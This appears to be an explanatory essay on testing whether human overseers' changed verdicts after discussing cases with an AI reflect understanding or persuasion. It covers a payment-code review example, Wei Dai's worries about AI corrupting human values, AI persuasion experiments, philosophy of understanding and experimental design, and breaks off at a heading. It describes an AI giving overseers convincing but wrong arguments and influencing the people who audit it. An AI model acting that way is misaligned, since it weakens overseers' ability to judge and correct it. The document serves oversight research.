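# Telling Local from General Changes in Human Overseers' Verdicts After AI Discussion

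## The problem: an overseer has changed their mind after talking to an AI

An *overseer* is a person whose judgments of an AI system's outputs or proposals are used to approve, correct or train it. The overseer may be an engineer reading code that a model wrote, an official weighing a model's policy advice, or a paid rater scoring its answers. A *verdict* is an overseer's recorded judgment on a single case, whether a yes or no, a rating or a probability. Some overseers discuss their cases with an AI and then change some of their verdicts. It is hard to tell whether they have learned something about the work or the AI has merely influenced them. One source of evidence is whether their verdicts change only on the cases they discussed or also on cases that never came up.

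Suppose a reviewer at a card payment company must approve every software change an AI system writes before it goes live. She judges sixty changes alone, discusses ten of them with an AI assistant, and a few days later judges all sixty again without it. Each of the ten makes the software automatically resend a payment request when the first attempt gets no answer. On her first pass, she approves four of the ten and rejects six because a resent request might charge a customer twice. The assistant argues that this cannot happen because every request carries a unique label, and the bank's server ignores any request whose label it has already received. On her second pass, she approves eight of the ten.

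The assistant may well be right, since engineers do use labels of this kind for this purpose. But suppose the bank's server deletes a label after a day, and some of the ten changes keep resending for three days. Then the argument holds for only some of the changes, and a reviewer who accepted it for all ten has approved code that will occasionally charge a customer twice.

She had good reason to want the help. Some of the changes run to thousands of lines and touch parts of the system she has never worked on, and finding every fault in them might take longer than writing them herself. Checking a fault someone else points out is far less work than finding it. If the assistant claims that line 412 discards an error message, she can go to that line and check. Help like this lets people judge work they could not judge alone, and as AI systems take on harder work, more of it will be work of this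 kind.

Unlike line 412, some of what the assistant tells her cannot be checked by reading the code. For example, the code does not show how long the bank's server keeps a label. To check that, she would have to think of the question, find the bank's documentation and trust it. When she cannot check, or does not, she is listening to an argument from an assistant that is quicker and more fluent than she is. It may also share blind spots with the system that wrote the code, particularly if both run on the same model. If the company trains its coding system on her verdicts, a mistake she picked up from the assistant becomes part of the next version's training.

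### Corruption without ill will

The computer engineer Wei Dai described this worry in general form in two posts from December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (GreaterWrong, 2018). Machine learning systems can fail badly on inputs unlike those in their training, and an attacker can construct adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary but produce wildly wrong outputs. Dai saw no reason to think human values lack similar weaknesses. A person's sense of what is good formed in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range it may give answers close to random.

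An AI could trigger such failures while sincerely trying to help. Dai's examples include giving people power faster than their moral development can keep up with, and offering them new pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist. In the example closest to oversight, a person asks for help with a moral or philosophical question, and the AI looks for arguments that the person will find convincing and gives them one that is extremely convincing but wrong.

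Dai's other problem was deliberate manipulation, where he saw an imbalance between attack and defence. It is easy to measure whether an AI has changed someone's mind, but there is no comparable measure of whether an AI has protected them from manipulation, because it is unclear how to distinguish manipulation from useful information or discussion. The payment company has the same difficulty with its reviewer, because it can see little beyond the fact that she changed her mind.

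One commenter thought Dai's comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and should notice when a situation is beyond what their quick intuitions can handle. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that this may protect people from other people much of the time. But both can err in the same direction, and he doubted that the check would survive a much more powerful search for ways around it. Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong at all if those values are themselves the standard. On that view, no change in a person's values could count as "corruption".

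The usual answer is idealized reflection, and Dai had sketched a version of it in the earlier of the two posts. In this version, a person, perhaps as a detailed computer emulation of their brain, lives in familiar and supportive surroundings with other people for company, out of reach of anyone who might manipulate them. Whatever such people would settle on after long reflection could serve as the standard. An AI that aimed at this standard would still learn from actual people, but only as a means to that end, and could stop relying on them if they became corrupted. In the discussion, a commenter suggested something similar for AIs that accept human correction. The person whose correction counts could be a suitable idealization, or a human in some safe environment, instead of a human in the real world.

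One participant at first resisted this because he would often trust real people experiencing a situation over idealized people reasoning about it from afar. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. He accepted the reply that an idealized person may choose any experience they think would improve their views. Another commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer: reflection itself is dangerous because it leads people to grand theories with terrible conclusions, and gut instinct is the safeguard. Dai responded that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience, and later suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other. That seems sensible, but it leaves open what to do when they disagree.

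The standard is useful as a definition: a change in the reviewer's verdicts is a corruption if she would reject it after reflecting under protection, and an improvement if she would endorse it. But the company can't use it as a test, because nobody can carry out that reflection. The company can instead have her judge again without the assistant, and compare her verdicts with those of colleagues who never talked to it. These checks are weaker, because neither shows what she would think under ideal conditions.

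### How persuasive current systems are

When Dai wrote, an AI that could out-argue skilled people was mostly hypothetical. There is now direct evidence of one, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with either a human persuader or an AI, and then rated the stance again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuading AIs were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online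 workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect over the control chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
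| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place at any moment in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Slowing the AI down did close the gap. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to about 50 words and delayed them by about a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. Across the thirteen groups in this analysis, persuasive effect correlated strongly with the number of claims, and more strongly than with the number of accurate claims. This comparison cannot establish why, and Hackenburg and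 colleagues list several explanations that their data do not distinguish between.

The conversations also changed behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the payment company. The AIs in these experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas a review assistant normally is not. The participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy, while the reviewer is judging work in her own field, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The reviewer also knows she is talking to an AI. Participants did not know whether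 they were, although earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive. The AI's effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. That is less reassuring for oversight than for elections, since an approval usually takes effect the same day. Hackenburg and colleagues list people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned system might try to influence, but they did not experiment on any. Their results establish that AI can change people's minds, but not how often it does so when a reviewer asks for help. They measured only attitudes on the issue under discussion, so the results also do not show whether opinions on neighbouring questions moved.

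### Why the verdict alone does not settle it

In the company's records, four of the reviewer's verdicts change from "reject" to "approve". The records would look the same if she had understood how the labels work and looked up how long the bank keeps them, if she had stopped following the explanation and gone along with an assistant that sounded confident, or if a manager had told every reviewer that week to hold up fewer changes.

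The company could ask her, but even a sincere answer may be a poor guide. In the persuasion experiments, participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So the reviewer may sincerely report that the conversation taught her something, even if what it told her was false. Reading the transcript helps only if the reader can judge its arguments, a skill that was already scarce.

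A more obvious test is whether her new verdicts are correct. The company should check this where it reasonably can, but often it can't, because it brought in AI help for cases that nobody could readily settle. A double charge might appear only when the bank's server fails to answer for more than a day, which could happen once a year or never. Policy advice is even harder to check, because results take years to arrive and nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. A second expert can help, unless that expert has been using the same assistant.

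Knowing the right answer settles only part of the question. The reviewer might approve a change because the assistant sounded confident, and the change might happen to be fine. Her verdict would then be correct, but she would be no better prepared to judge the next change. She might also learn something true about the labels, apply it to a change with an unrelated defect, and get that case wrong.

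### Looking at the cases nobody discussed

The ten changes that the reviewer and the assistant talked about are *discussed cases*. The other fifty provide evidence that these ten cannot. Suppose that twenty of the fifty also resend payment requests, so the argument about labels applies equally to them, although the reviewer and the assistant never mentioned them. These are *related cases*, which were not discussed but depend on the same principle or facts as a discussed case. The last thirty are *unrelated cases*, which deal with matters the conversation has no bearing on, such as date formats on receipts and the layout of a settings page.

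The company also needs other reviewers to compare her with. The reviewer is an *exposed overseer*, because she has discussed some cases with the AI. A *reference overseer* is a comparable reviewer who judges the same sixty cases over the same period without discussing any of them with the AI. If a manager's memo made the whole department more lenient, reference overseers will have grown more lenient too, and the company will not attribute the memo's effect to the AI. Reference overseers can be as wrong as anyone, so their verdicts are not a standard of correctness.

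Once the company has compared the changes in her verdicts with the changes in theirs, it may find any of four basic patterns. Her verdicts may not have changed anywhere, though she may now hold the same views for better reasons, which a yes-or-no verdict wouldn't show. She may approve more of the ten discussed cases but treat the other twenty resending changes as she did before. She may approve more of those twenty as well, while her verdicts on receipts and settings pages stay the same. Or her verdicts may have changed everywhere, including on date formats, where the argument about labels gives her no reason to judge differently.

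Real results will often be mixed. She might move a good deal on the discussed cases and somewhat less on the related ones. *Exposure-specific change* is the part of the change on discussed cases that does not appear on related cases. *Generalized change* is change on undiscussed cases beyond what reference overseers show, whether it stays within the related cases or also reaches the unrelated ones. These terms describe where her verdicts moved, not why, so neither kind of change shows whether she gained understanding or was merely persuaded. For example, a reviewer who believes a false claim about how every bank treats its labels will also approve more of the twenty changes she never discussed.

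## Why understanding is expected to spread and persuasion to stay put

Suppose that on her second pass the reviewer approves more of the twenty related changes and judges receipts and settings pages as before. It is tempting to conclude that she learned something. If she had changed her verdicts on the ten discussed cases alone, it would be tempting to conclude that the assistant had merely talked her round. The reasoning behind both conclusions runs roughly as follows:

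1. To understand why a verdict is right is to grasp a reason that makes it right.
2. A reason applies to every case that meets its conditions, and to no others.
3. So someone who comes to understand why a verdict is right will revise their verdicts on other cases that meet the conditions, and leave the rest alone.
4. Persuasion without understanding works through something peculiar to the discussed case, such as the persuader's wording, framing or pressure.
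5. Where that something is absent, the person has no reason to judge differently.
6. So persuasion without understanding will change verdicts on the discussed cases only.

The assistant's reason about labels applies to a change only if it stops resending within a day, before the bank's server deletes the label. Suppose fourteen of the twenty related changes stop within a day and the other six continue for three days. A reviewer who understands the reason will approve more of the fourteen and none of the six. If she approved some of the six on her first pass, she will now reject them. Her total number of approvals might then stay about the same, and a company that counted only approvals would miss what she had learned.

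### Understanding as an ability

The first half of the argument finds its best support in the work of the philosopher Alison Hills, who set out an account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). Let p be a moral claim and q the reason why it is true. On Hills's account, a person who understands why p judges that p is true and that q is the reason, and can do six things in the right sort of circumstances:

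- follow someone else's explanation of why p
- explain it in their own words
- conclude from q that p is true, or probably true
- draw a similar conclusion, p′, from similar information, q′
- give q as the explanation on learning that p
- give q′ as the explanation on learning that p′

Two of these abilities concern new cases, so on this account spreading is part of understanding. Someone who could never handle a similar case would not fully understand the first one. Understanding also requires truth, as knowledge does. A reviewer who wrongly thinks banks keep labels forever does not understand why the ten changes are safe, even if she applies that belief consistently.

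Although Hills was writing about morality and double charges are mostly a matter of engineering, nothing in the six abilities is specific to morality. Dishaw (2024) observes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that most recent work treats moral understanding as one kind of understanding why something is so.

Hills contrasts this with pure moral testimony, a moral claim that comes without reasons. A hearer who trusts it bases their judgment entirely on someone else's. Hills accepts that people can gain knowledge this way, but holds that they do not usually gain understanding, because the abilities it requires take practice, as swimming does. Citing the 2009 article, Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, adds that Hills considers understanding the only reliable way to do the right thing, and essential to justifying oneself to others. A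 payment company would want its reviewers to make the right decisions reliably and to be able to justify them.

Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that shows the difference. Peter is committed to opposing sexism, but on his own he recognizes only the glaring cases. When someone explains why a subtler remark is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he can't work out whether the next subtle remark is sexist too. Jones thinks he should take the word of the women who can. Peter's case also shows that a good explanation may change one verdict for a good reason without changing verdicts on similar cases. He can follow an explanation, which is one of the six abilities, but he can't yet extend it. Comparing his verdicts before and after such a conversation would reveal only exposure-specific change.

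*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defends a simpler account than Hills's, on which moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills leaves no room for the importance of first-hand experience. Christopher Hitchens's change of mind about waterboarding is a plausible example of what such experience can add. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, describes continuing disagreement over whether understanding involves an ability to reason about morality at all. This dispute matters less here because an ability to know right from wrong would also show itself in more than one case, so on either account a person who understands should do better on new cases. The accounts differ more over whether that person must be able to explain their verdicts.

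### The weakest premise

The other half of the argument, that persuasion stays put, works well for some kinds of influence. Suppose the assistant describes rejecting one change as "holding up a fix that customers have been waiting for", or asks the reviewer three times whether she is sure, and she gives in. When she later reviews a change she never discussed, the assistant isn't framing it that way or pressing her, and nothing it said earlier applies. Unless she drew a wider lesson from the discussion, she has no reason to judge this change differently than she would have before.

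In the debate on testimony, the philosopher Howell similarly argues that a moral judgment someone takes on trust may be "cognitively isolated", cut off from the rest of what they believe. Hills replies that it need not be. The judgment that helping the needy is right could fit with everything else a person thinks, and trusting a reliable source could be a first step towards a well-connected set of judgments. Judgments that don't come from testimony can also be isolated, since someone may "just see" that stem cell research is all right without connecting this to any other moral view.

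Hills's reply points to the weakest premise in the argument, that persuasion without understanding works through something peculiar to the discussed case. Much of what people take on trust is general. One of Hills's examples of pure testimony is "it is wrong to eat animals". Someone who believed this on a friend's word, without grasping the reasons, would change their verdict on thousands of meals they had never discussed with that friend. Similarly, the reviewer might take it purely on trust that the bank ignores repeated requests, and approve all twenty related changes.

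The assistant rarely gives the reviewer pure testimony, because it also offers reasons. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. One conversation can include both. The reviewer may trust the assistant's account of how the bank behaves and work out for herself what follows from it. Her new verdicts would then rest partly on understanding and partly on the assistant's word, and the change would extend as far as the claim she trusted applies.

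### When a reason stays in one part of the mind

The first half of the argument also has a gap. The third step follows from the second only if people use a reason wherever it applies, and David Lewis and philosophers after him have given grounds to doubt that they do.

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis says he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he didn't notice because his beliefs lay in overlapping fragments and he used different ones in different situations. Once he put them together, he decided that both ran northeast–southwest.

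Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, gives a more everyday example from a friend. During a thunderstorm the power went out and the television went dark, so the friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to switch on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity (it would be odd to say otherwise) but failed to use that knowledge.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose describing a person with an "access table", which lists situations and the information the person can immediately use in each. In their example, Jack can say at once which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but he can't name her when asked who lives in apartment 23-H. A table for the payment reviewer might have one row for the question "could a resent request charge a customer twice?" and another for reading through a long change to find faults.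 She may have the argument about labels ready only when faced with the question, as she was in her conversation with the assistant. Most of her work is closer to reading through a long change, so she could understand the argument and still leave her verdicts on related cases unchanged.

Containment may even be sensible. Egan argues that fragmentation can benefit people who form beliefs unreliably, because it keeps a bad belief from spreading to their other beliefs by inference. A reviewer who half trusts the assistant might accept its argument for the ten changes they went through together, but refuse to extend it to others until she has checked with the bank. Her caution would look the same in the company's records as giving in to pressure.

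Fragmentation can also produce spread without new information. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers know how to spell "dreamt", yet they have to search for the answer. In Elga and Rayo's view, finding it makes old information available for a new purpose. Similarly, the reviewer may have known about labels for years without thinking of them when she reviewed code. If the assistant merely reminded her of them, her verdicts could improve on all the related cases.

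### What a defender can answer

A defender of the argument can point out that Hills requires an ability, and people don't use every ability all the time. The company could give the reviewer a chance to use hers by asking, for each related change, whether a resent request might charge a customer twice. But a question can give away the answer. Egan describes a woman, Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. If a reviewer needs somebody to mention labels before she sees that they matter, she has recognized the reason but hasn't shown that she would find it on her own, as her job requires.

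Giving the reviewer time may help more. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, argue that rational people need not see everything that follows from what they know, but must often think to bring their beliefs together. If they are right, a reviewer who understands the argument should apply it more widely after she has had a chance to think, and a test within the hour might come too soon. The defender can also accept imperfect spread. *Comments on Elga and Rayo (2021)* suggests a graded standard, on which a person does better the more widely a new belief spreads. The third step of the argument then becomes the weaker claim that someone who understands will usually revise some of the related cases, and evidence of that tendency is still useful to the company.

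The defender also objects that fragmentation explains too much. If every unrevised verdict could belong to its own fragment, no pattern of verdicts would count against understanding. Elga and Rayo accept that the situations in an access table must not be so narrow that the table merely lists what the person does. The company should therefore predict beforehand where she will use the argument, for example when reviewing payments but not when reviewing refunds, and then check whether the prediction holds.

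The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than supposing that people give credence to impossible situations, but still calls it a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation, that people have trouble processing what they have in mind. On the second explanation, a reviewer faced with thousands of lines of code may remember the argument perfectly well and still fail to work out how long the change keeps resending. Under either explanation, a lack of spread is only weak evidence that she failed to understand.

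### Six explanations and what each predicts

The company can compare six explanations of why the reviewer changed her verdicts. The assistant may have told her a fact about a single change, for instance that it runs only on a test server. She may have grasped the principle about labels, including its time limit. The assistant may have worn her down on the cases they discussed, or she may have merely copied its answers on them; both count as case-bound persuasion. She may have come to trust AI systems more, including the one that wrote the code. The conversation may have made her more lenient about everything. Or she may sincerely believe that banks never delete labels.

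The table gives the simplest prediction for each, assuming that she applies what she took from the conversation and that reference overseers do not change.

| Explanation | Discussed cases | Related cases | Unrelated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case-specific fact | Change | No change | No change |
| Grasped principle | Change where its conditions hold | Change where its conditions hold | No change |
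| Case-bound persuasion | Change | No change | No change |
| Deference to the AI | Change | Change | Change |
| Greater general leniency | Change | Change | Change |
| False principle, sincerely adopted | Change where it seems to apply | Change where it seems to apply | No change |

At this level of detail, six explanations produce only three patterns. A new fact about one case and pressure over one case both leave verdicts on the related cases unchanged, although the first is ordinary learning. A true principle and a false one both change verdicts on the related cases but no others. Deference and leniency both change verdicts on everything, including the date formats.

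The company can tell the true principle from the false one by looking more closely at the related cases. A reviewer who understands the time limit will reject the six changes that keep resending for three days, while one who thinks banks never delete labels will approve them. But the company can look for this difference only if it knows how long the bank keeps a label, and the assistant may be its best source for that.

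## Choosing the cases and deciding which ones are discussed

The company can write to the bank to ask how long it keeps a label, rather than take the assistant's word for it. It should settle facts like this before any reviewer talks to the assistant, because they determine which resending changes are safe. For some changes, nobody will be able to look up the answer. These can stay in the pool, but the company can use them only to tell whether verdicts moved, not whether they improved.

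The pool also needs a second topic. In the earlier example, thirty of the sixty changes resend payment requests and the other thirty have little in common. Suppose the company replaces those thirty with changes that all depend on one other principle, such as how to round an amount when converting it between currencies. Some reviewers can then discuss resending while others discuss rounding, and the changes on each group's topic serve as unrelated cases for the other group.

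### Rating which cases are related

The company can ask three payment engineers to decide which changes depend on the same principle. These engineers should take no other part in the study and see no verdicts or transcripts. The study's reviewers shouldn't make this decision, because rating the changes beforehand may lead them to notice connections they would otherwise have missed, and if they do it afterwards, the assistant may have influenced which changes they see as connected.

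The engineers need to judge, for any two changes, whether a good reason for approving or rejecting one would bear on the verdict on the other. Sixty changes make 1,770 pairs, so it is quicker for each engineer to sort the changes into piles that share a principle. The company can then drop any change that the engineers put in different piles. The engineers should ignore surface similarities, since two changes may sit in the same file and both mention timeouts although only one resends payments. They should also mark the changes that keep resending for three days, which belong in the resending pile even though the argument about labels fails for them.

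The company must decide the piles before it sees any results. If a reviewer reverses one verdict in ten at random, about five of her fifty undiscussed changes will get a different verdict the second time. Anyone who studies those five can probably find something that several of them share, perhaps that they touch refunds, and conclude that the lesson spread to refunds. Someone hoping for the opposite result can decide that the changes whose verdicts reversed were never really related. A dated list of the piles rules out both. The company can still explore other groupings later if it reports that it thought of them after seeing the data.

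The discussed and related changes should also be about equally difficult and have similar approval rates before the discussion. If reviewers already approve 95% of the related changes but only 40% of the discussed ones, approval of the related changes can rise by at most five percentage points. The effect would then look local even if reviewers applied what they learned widely. A few pilot reviewers, who take no further part in the study, can judge all sixty changes to estimate the initial approval rates.

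Suppose twenty-one of the thirty resending changes stop within a day and nine continue for three days. Within each kind, the company ranks the changes by the pilot reviewers' approval rate and divides them into groups of three, so that the changes in each group have similar approval rates. It then picks one change from each group at random for discussion. That gives ten discussed changes and twenty related ones, of which fourteen stop within a day and six continue for three days. The company can use the same procedure for the rounding changes.

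### Drawing lots for people and for cases

All reviewers give their first verdicts on all sixty changes before they know who will talk to the assistant or about what. The company then draws lots to decide which reviewers will discuss resending, which will discuss rounding and which will be reference overseers. It also draws ten changes separately for each reviewer who will talk to the assistant, so that a change one reviewer discusses is, for another, only related to the changes discussed.

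Assigning reviewers to the exposed and reference groups at random makes the groups alike on average. If reviewers volunteered, the exposed group might contain more people who already trusted AI or who found the work hard. Choosing the discussed changes at random also makes them similar, on average, to the related changes. If reviewers chose which changes to discuss, they might pick the ones they felt least sure about, and their verdicts on those would probably have shifted even without a discussion.

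Many experiments have randomised only the cases. In the court trial that *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses, a single judge saw a computed risk score for some defendants but not others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that a judge who wants to be consistent may infer patterns from the scores and apply them where no score appears, or may ignore the scores. The trial's analysts looked for such carryover in 1,891 cases and found no statistically significant sign of it, although the test may have been too weak to detect it.

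The payment company wants to measure carryover. Suppose approvals rise by 30 points on the discussed changes and 20 points on the related ones. Comparing the two within the same reviewers gives a difference of 10 points, which is the exposure-specific change, but it subtracts out the 20-point rise that may be carryover. Determining whether the conversations caused that rise requires a comparison with reviewers who never talked to the assistant. The next section explains how to combine the comparisons.

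Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance examined how repeated exposure changes people. Their "skilling effect" compares the results of people who lose the algorithm's help after having it on every earlier decision with those of people who never had it. A positive effect suggests that the help made people better at deciding alone, and a negative one suggests that it made them worse. This is close to generalized change, but it measures the quality of outcomes and doesn't separate related cases from unrelated ones.

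To estimate it, Wang and Baiocchi propose helping some people throughout the trial, never helping others, and starting or stopping help for the rest at staggered times. This design needs at least two people per period, and many more for a precise estimate. A company might need it when making the assistant permanent, but not when testing a single conversation. Such a company could also randomly vary how many changes each reviewer discusses, since Raji and Liu argue that people may respond more to an algorithm the more often they see its advice.

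### The New Haven experiment

A deliberative poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002 assigned topics in much the same way. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers questions, discusses the issues with one another and with experts, and then answers the same questions again. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* that 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed by telephone attended the weekend of discussions. The two issues were whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses.

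The organizers randomly divided participants into sixteen small groups. Eight groups, chosen by lot, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone returned to both issues on Sunday. Participants answered the same questions in the first interview, after the Saturday morning session, and at the end. The table gives average opinions on scales from −1 to 1. Higher numbers mean more support for expanding the airport rather than closing it to passengers, or for non-compulsory tax sharing rather than local control.

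| Opinion | Discussed first | First interview | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport expansion | Airport | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Airport expansion | Tax sharing | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |
| Tax sharing | Airport | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
| Tax sharing | Tax sharing | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |

By the middle of Saturday, people who had discussed tax sharing had moved 0.313 towards it, while people who had discussed the airport had barely moved on tax sharing. Correct answers to factual questions about tax sharing rose by 40 percentage points among those who had discussed it and by 6 among those who had not. On a second scale, which compared non-compulsory with compulsory sharing, the two groups did not differ significantly.

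Opinions on the airport fell by 0.168 among people who had discussed it and by 0.085 among people who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues attribute most of this change to reading and conversation at home before the weekend. This is plausible because the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the preceding year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. But discussing tax sharing might also have affected opinions on the airport, perhaps by making people think more about the region as a whole. Every participant had discussed one issue or the other, so the study had no comparison group without any discussion. The payment company therefore needs reference overseers as well as two topics.

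Topics should also be about equally familiar. *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* (2010), the published version of the New Haven study, reports a correlation of −0.61 across seven deliberative polls between how much participants knew beforehand and how far opinion moved. If reviewers know far more about rounding than about resending, the two conversations may have very different effects even if the assistant argues equally well in both.

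### Why the company should not pick the biggest disagreements

The reviewer's verdicts on the changes where she and the assistant disagree most would probably move towards the assistant's even if the two never spoke. This matters because those changes are the natural ones to have her discuss. The shift would come from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves.

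Suppose the reviewer rates each change from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be safe. Her ratings average 60, and if she rated everything again, the two sets of ratings would have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.7. The assistant rates every change at 90, so the ten largest disagreements are on the ten changes she rated lowest, which average 20. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* describes the usual correction, which is to multiply the distance from the average by the correlation. Those ten ratings average 40 points below her overall average, so when she rates the same changes again, they should average about 28 points below it.

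| Changes | First average | Expected second average | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest disagreements | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Other fifty | 68 | 65.6 | −2.4 |

Nothing happened between the two ratings, yet the ten changes moved 14.4 points toward the assistant's view relative to the others. Some of her lowest ratings reflected real doubts, but others were low partly because she was tired or misread a line, and she is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same change again. If she had discussed those ten with the assistant, the company would have concluded that the conversation had a strong local effect.

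Choosing at random which changes to discuss avoids this. If the company wants to concentrate on disagreements, it can list the twenty largest and randomly pick ten to discuss, since the ten left over should regress just as much. It can also collect first verdicts twice, choosing the changes from one set and measuring movement from the other. In the example, the second set would already average about 32 on the chosen changes, so the company would expect no further rise.

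Reference overseers help only if the company picks their cases by the same rule. Her ten lowest-rated changes are not necessarily her colleagues' lowest, so there is no particular reason to expect their ratings of those ten to rebound. For each colleague, the company should use the ten changes on which that colleague disagreed most with the assistant.

### What the reference overseers do in the meantime

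In the simplest arrangement, reference overseers have no conversation and carry on with their work. Comparing them with exposed overseers shows the effect of the whole experience, including extra time spent thinking about code and any general change in how reviewers feel about AI. This is the right comparison if the company wants to know what will happen when it introduces the assistant.

A control group can talk to an AI about something irrelevant, which takes similar time and involves a similar machine. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this control with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Some participants talked to an AI that argued against their theory, some read a single message the AI wrote for them, and some chatted with it about subjects such as cats and dogs. Average belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 14.6 points after the argument, 11.8 after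 the single message and 1.4 after the irrelevant chat. Everyone started at 50 or above, so some regression to the mean was likely, but the small fall after the irrelevant chat shows that regression explains little of the effect.

The payment company's two topics provide this kind of control, because reviewers who discuss rounding have had an AI conversation unrelated to resending. But if any helpful conversation makes reviewers trust AI more, both groups will become more willing to approve AI-written code, and comparing them won't reveal the change. The company therefore still needs a group of reviewers who have no conversation with the AI.

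Another group can read the same facts without an AI. If its members change the same verdicts by the same amount, the facts are enough to explain the change, and the assistant's manner and the back-and-forth probably added little. In an earlier experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation but only 3.8 when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. That makes facts a likely cause, but participants got the facts from an AI, so the experiment does not show what effect reading them without one would have had.

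The reading has to match the conversation, which differs between reviewers. The company can pair each reader with an exposed overseer, extract the factual claims from that overseer's transcript and put them in a plain memo. Costello and colleagues used a language model to extract claims and found about 26 in a typical standard conversation. The memo should not carry a respected engineer's name, because that would replace one source of authority with another.

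### Judging the cases again

Second verdicts collected the same day show the conversation's immediate effect, while a month's delay shows what lasted and gives reviewers time to connect the argument with other changes. The company can draw half of each reviewer's changes for the same day and leave the rest for the later session, so that nobody judges any change more than twice.

People may remember their earlier answers. *Bringing light to the reading room* cites a 2011 study in which observers clearly recognized medical images they had seen a short time before, and the radiologists in its own study waited more than six months before a second reading. *Validation of digital microscopy* reports that the gap between readings in digital microscopy studies ranges from a few days to many months. For the payment company, memory could create a false local effect. A reviewer may repeat her old verdicts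 on the related changes because she remembers them and wants to be consistent, but feel free to revise her verdicts on the discussed ones because the assistant gave her a reason.

Parallel versions reduce this problem. The company can write two versions of a change that depend on the same principle and have the same right answer, but differ in the shop, the amounts and the names in the code. It randomly chooses which version each reviewer sees first, in case one is harder. It should keep some discussed changes in their original form, because a new version is a related case, and a reviewer who had only memorized the assistant's answer might not recognize it.

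Another solution is never to show anyone the same case twice. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), each case was judged without help, with one AI system and with another, by different readers each time. This prevents readers from remembering their earlier answers, but it also rules out before-and-after comparisons on individual cases. By contrast, doctors in *AD-CARE* (2026) diagnosed the same 100 cases twice on one day, always first without the AI and then with it, so any improvement could come partly from seeing the cases again.

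Having every reviewer work both with and without the assistant, in random order, depends on the effect of the first period wearing off. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used this design with a 28-day gap and found no statistically detectable carryover. But a reviewer who has understood how labels work should still understand it a month later, so she can't go back to being a reference overseer.

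### Conversations between reviewers and people who leave

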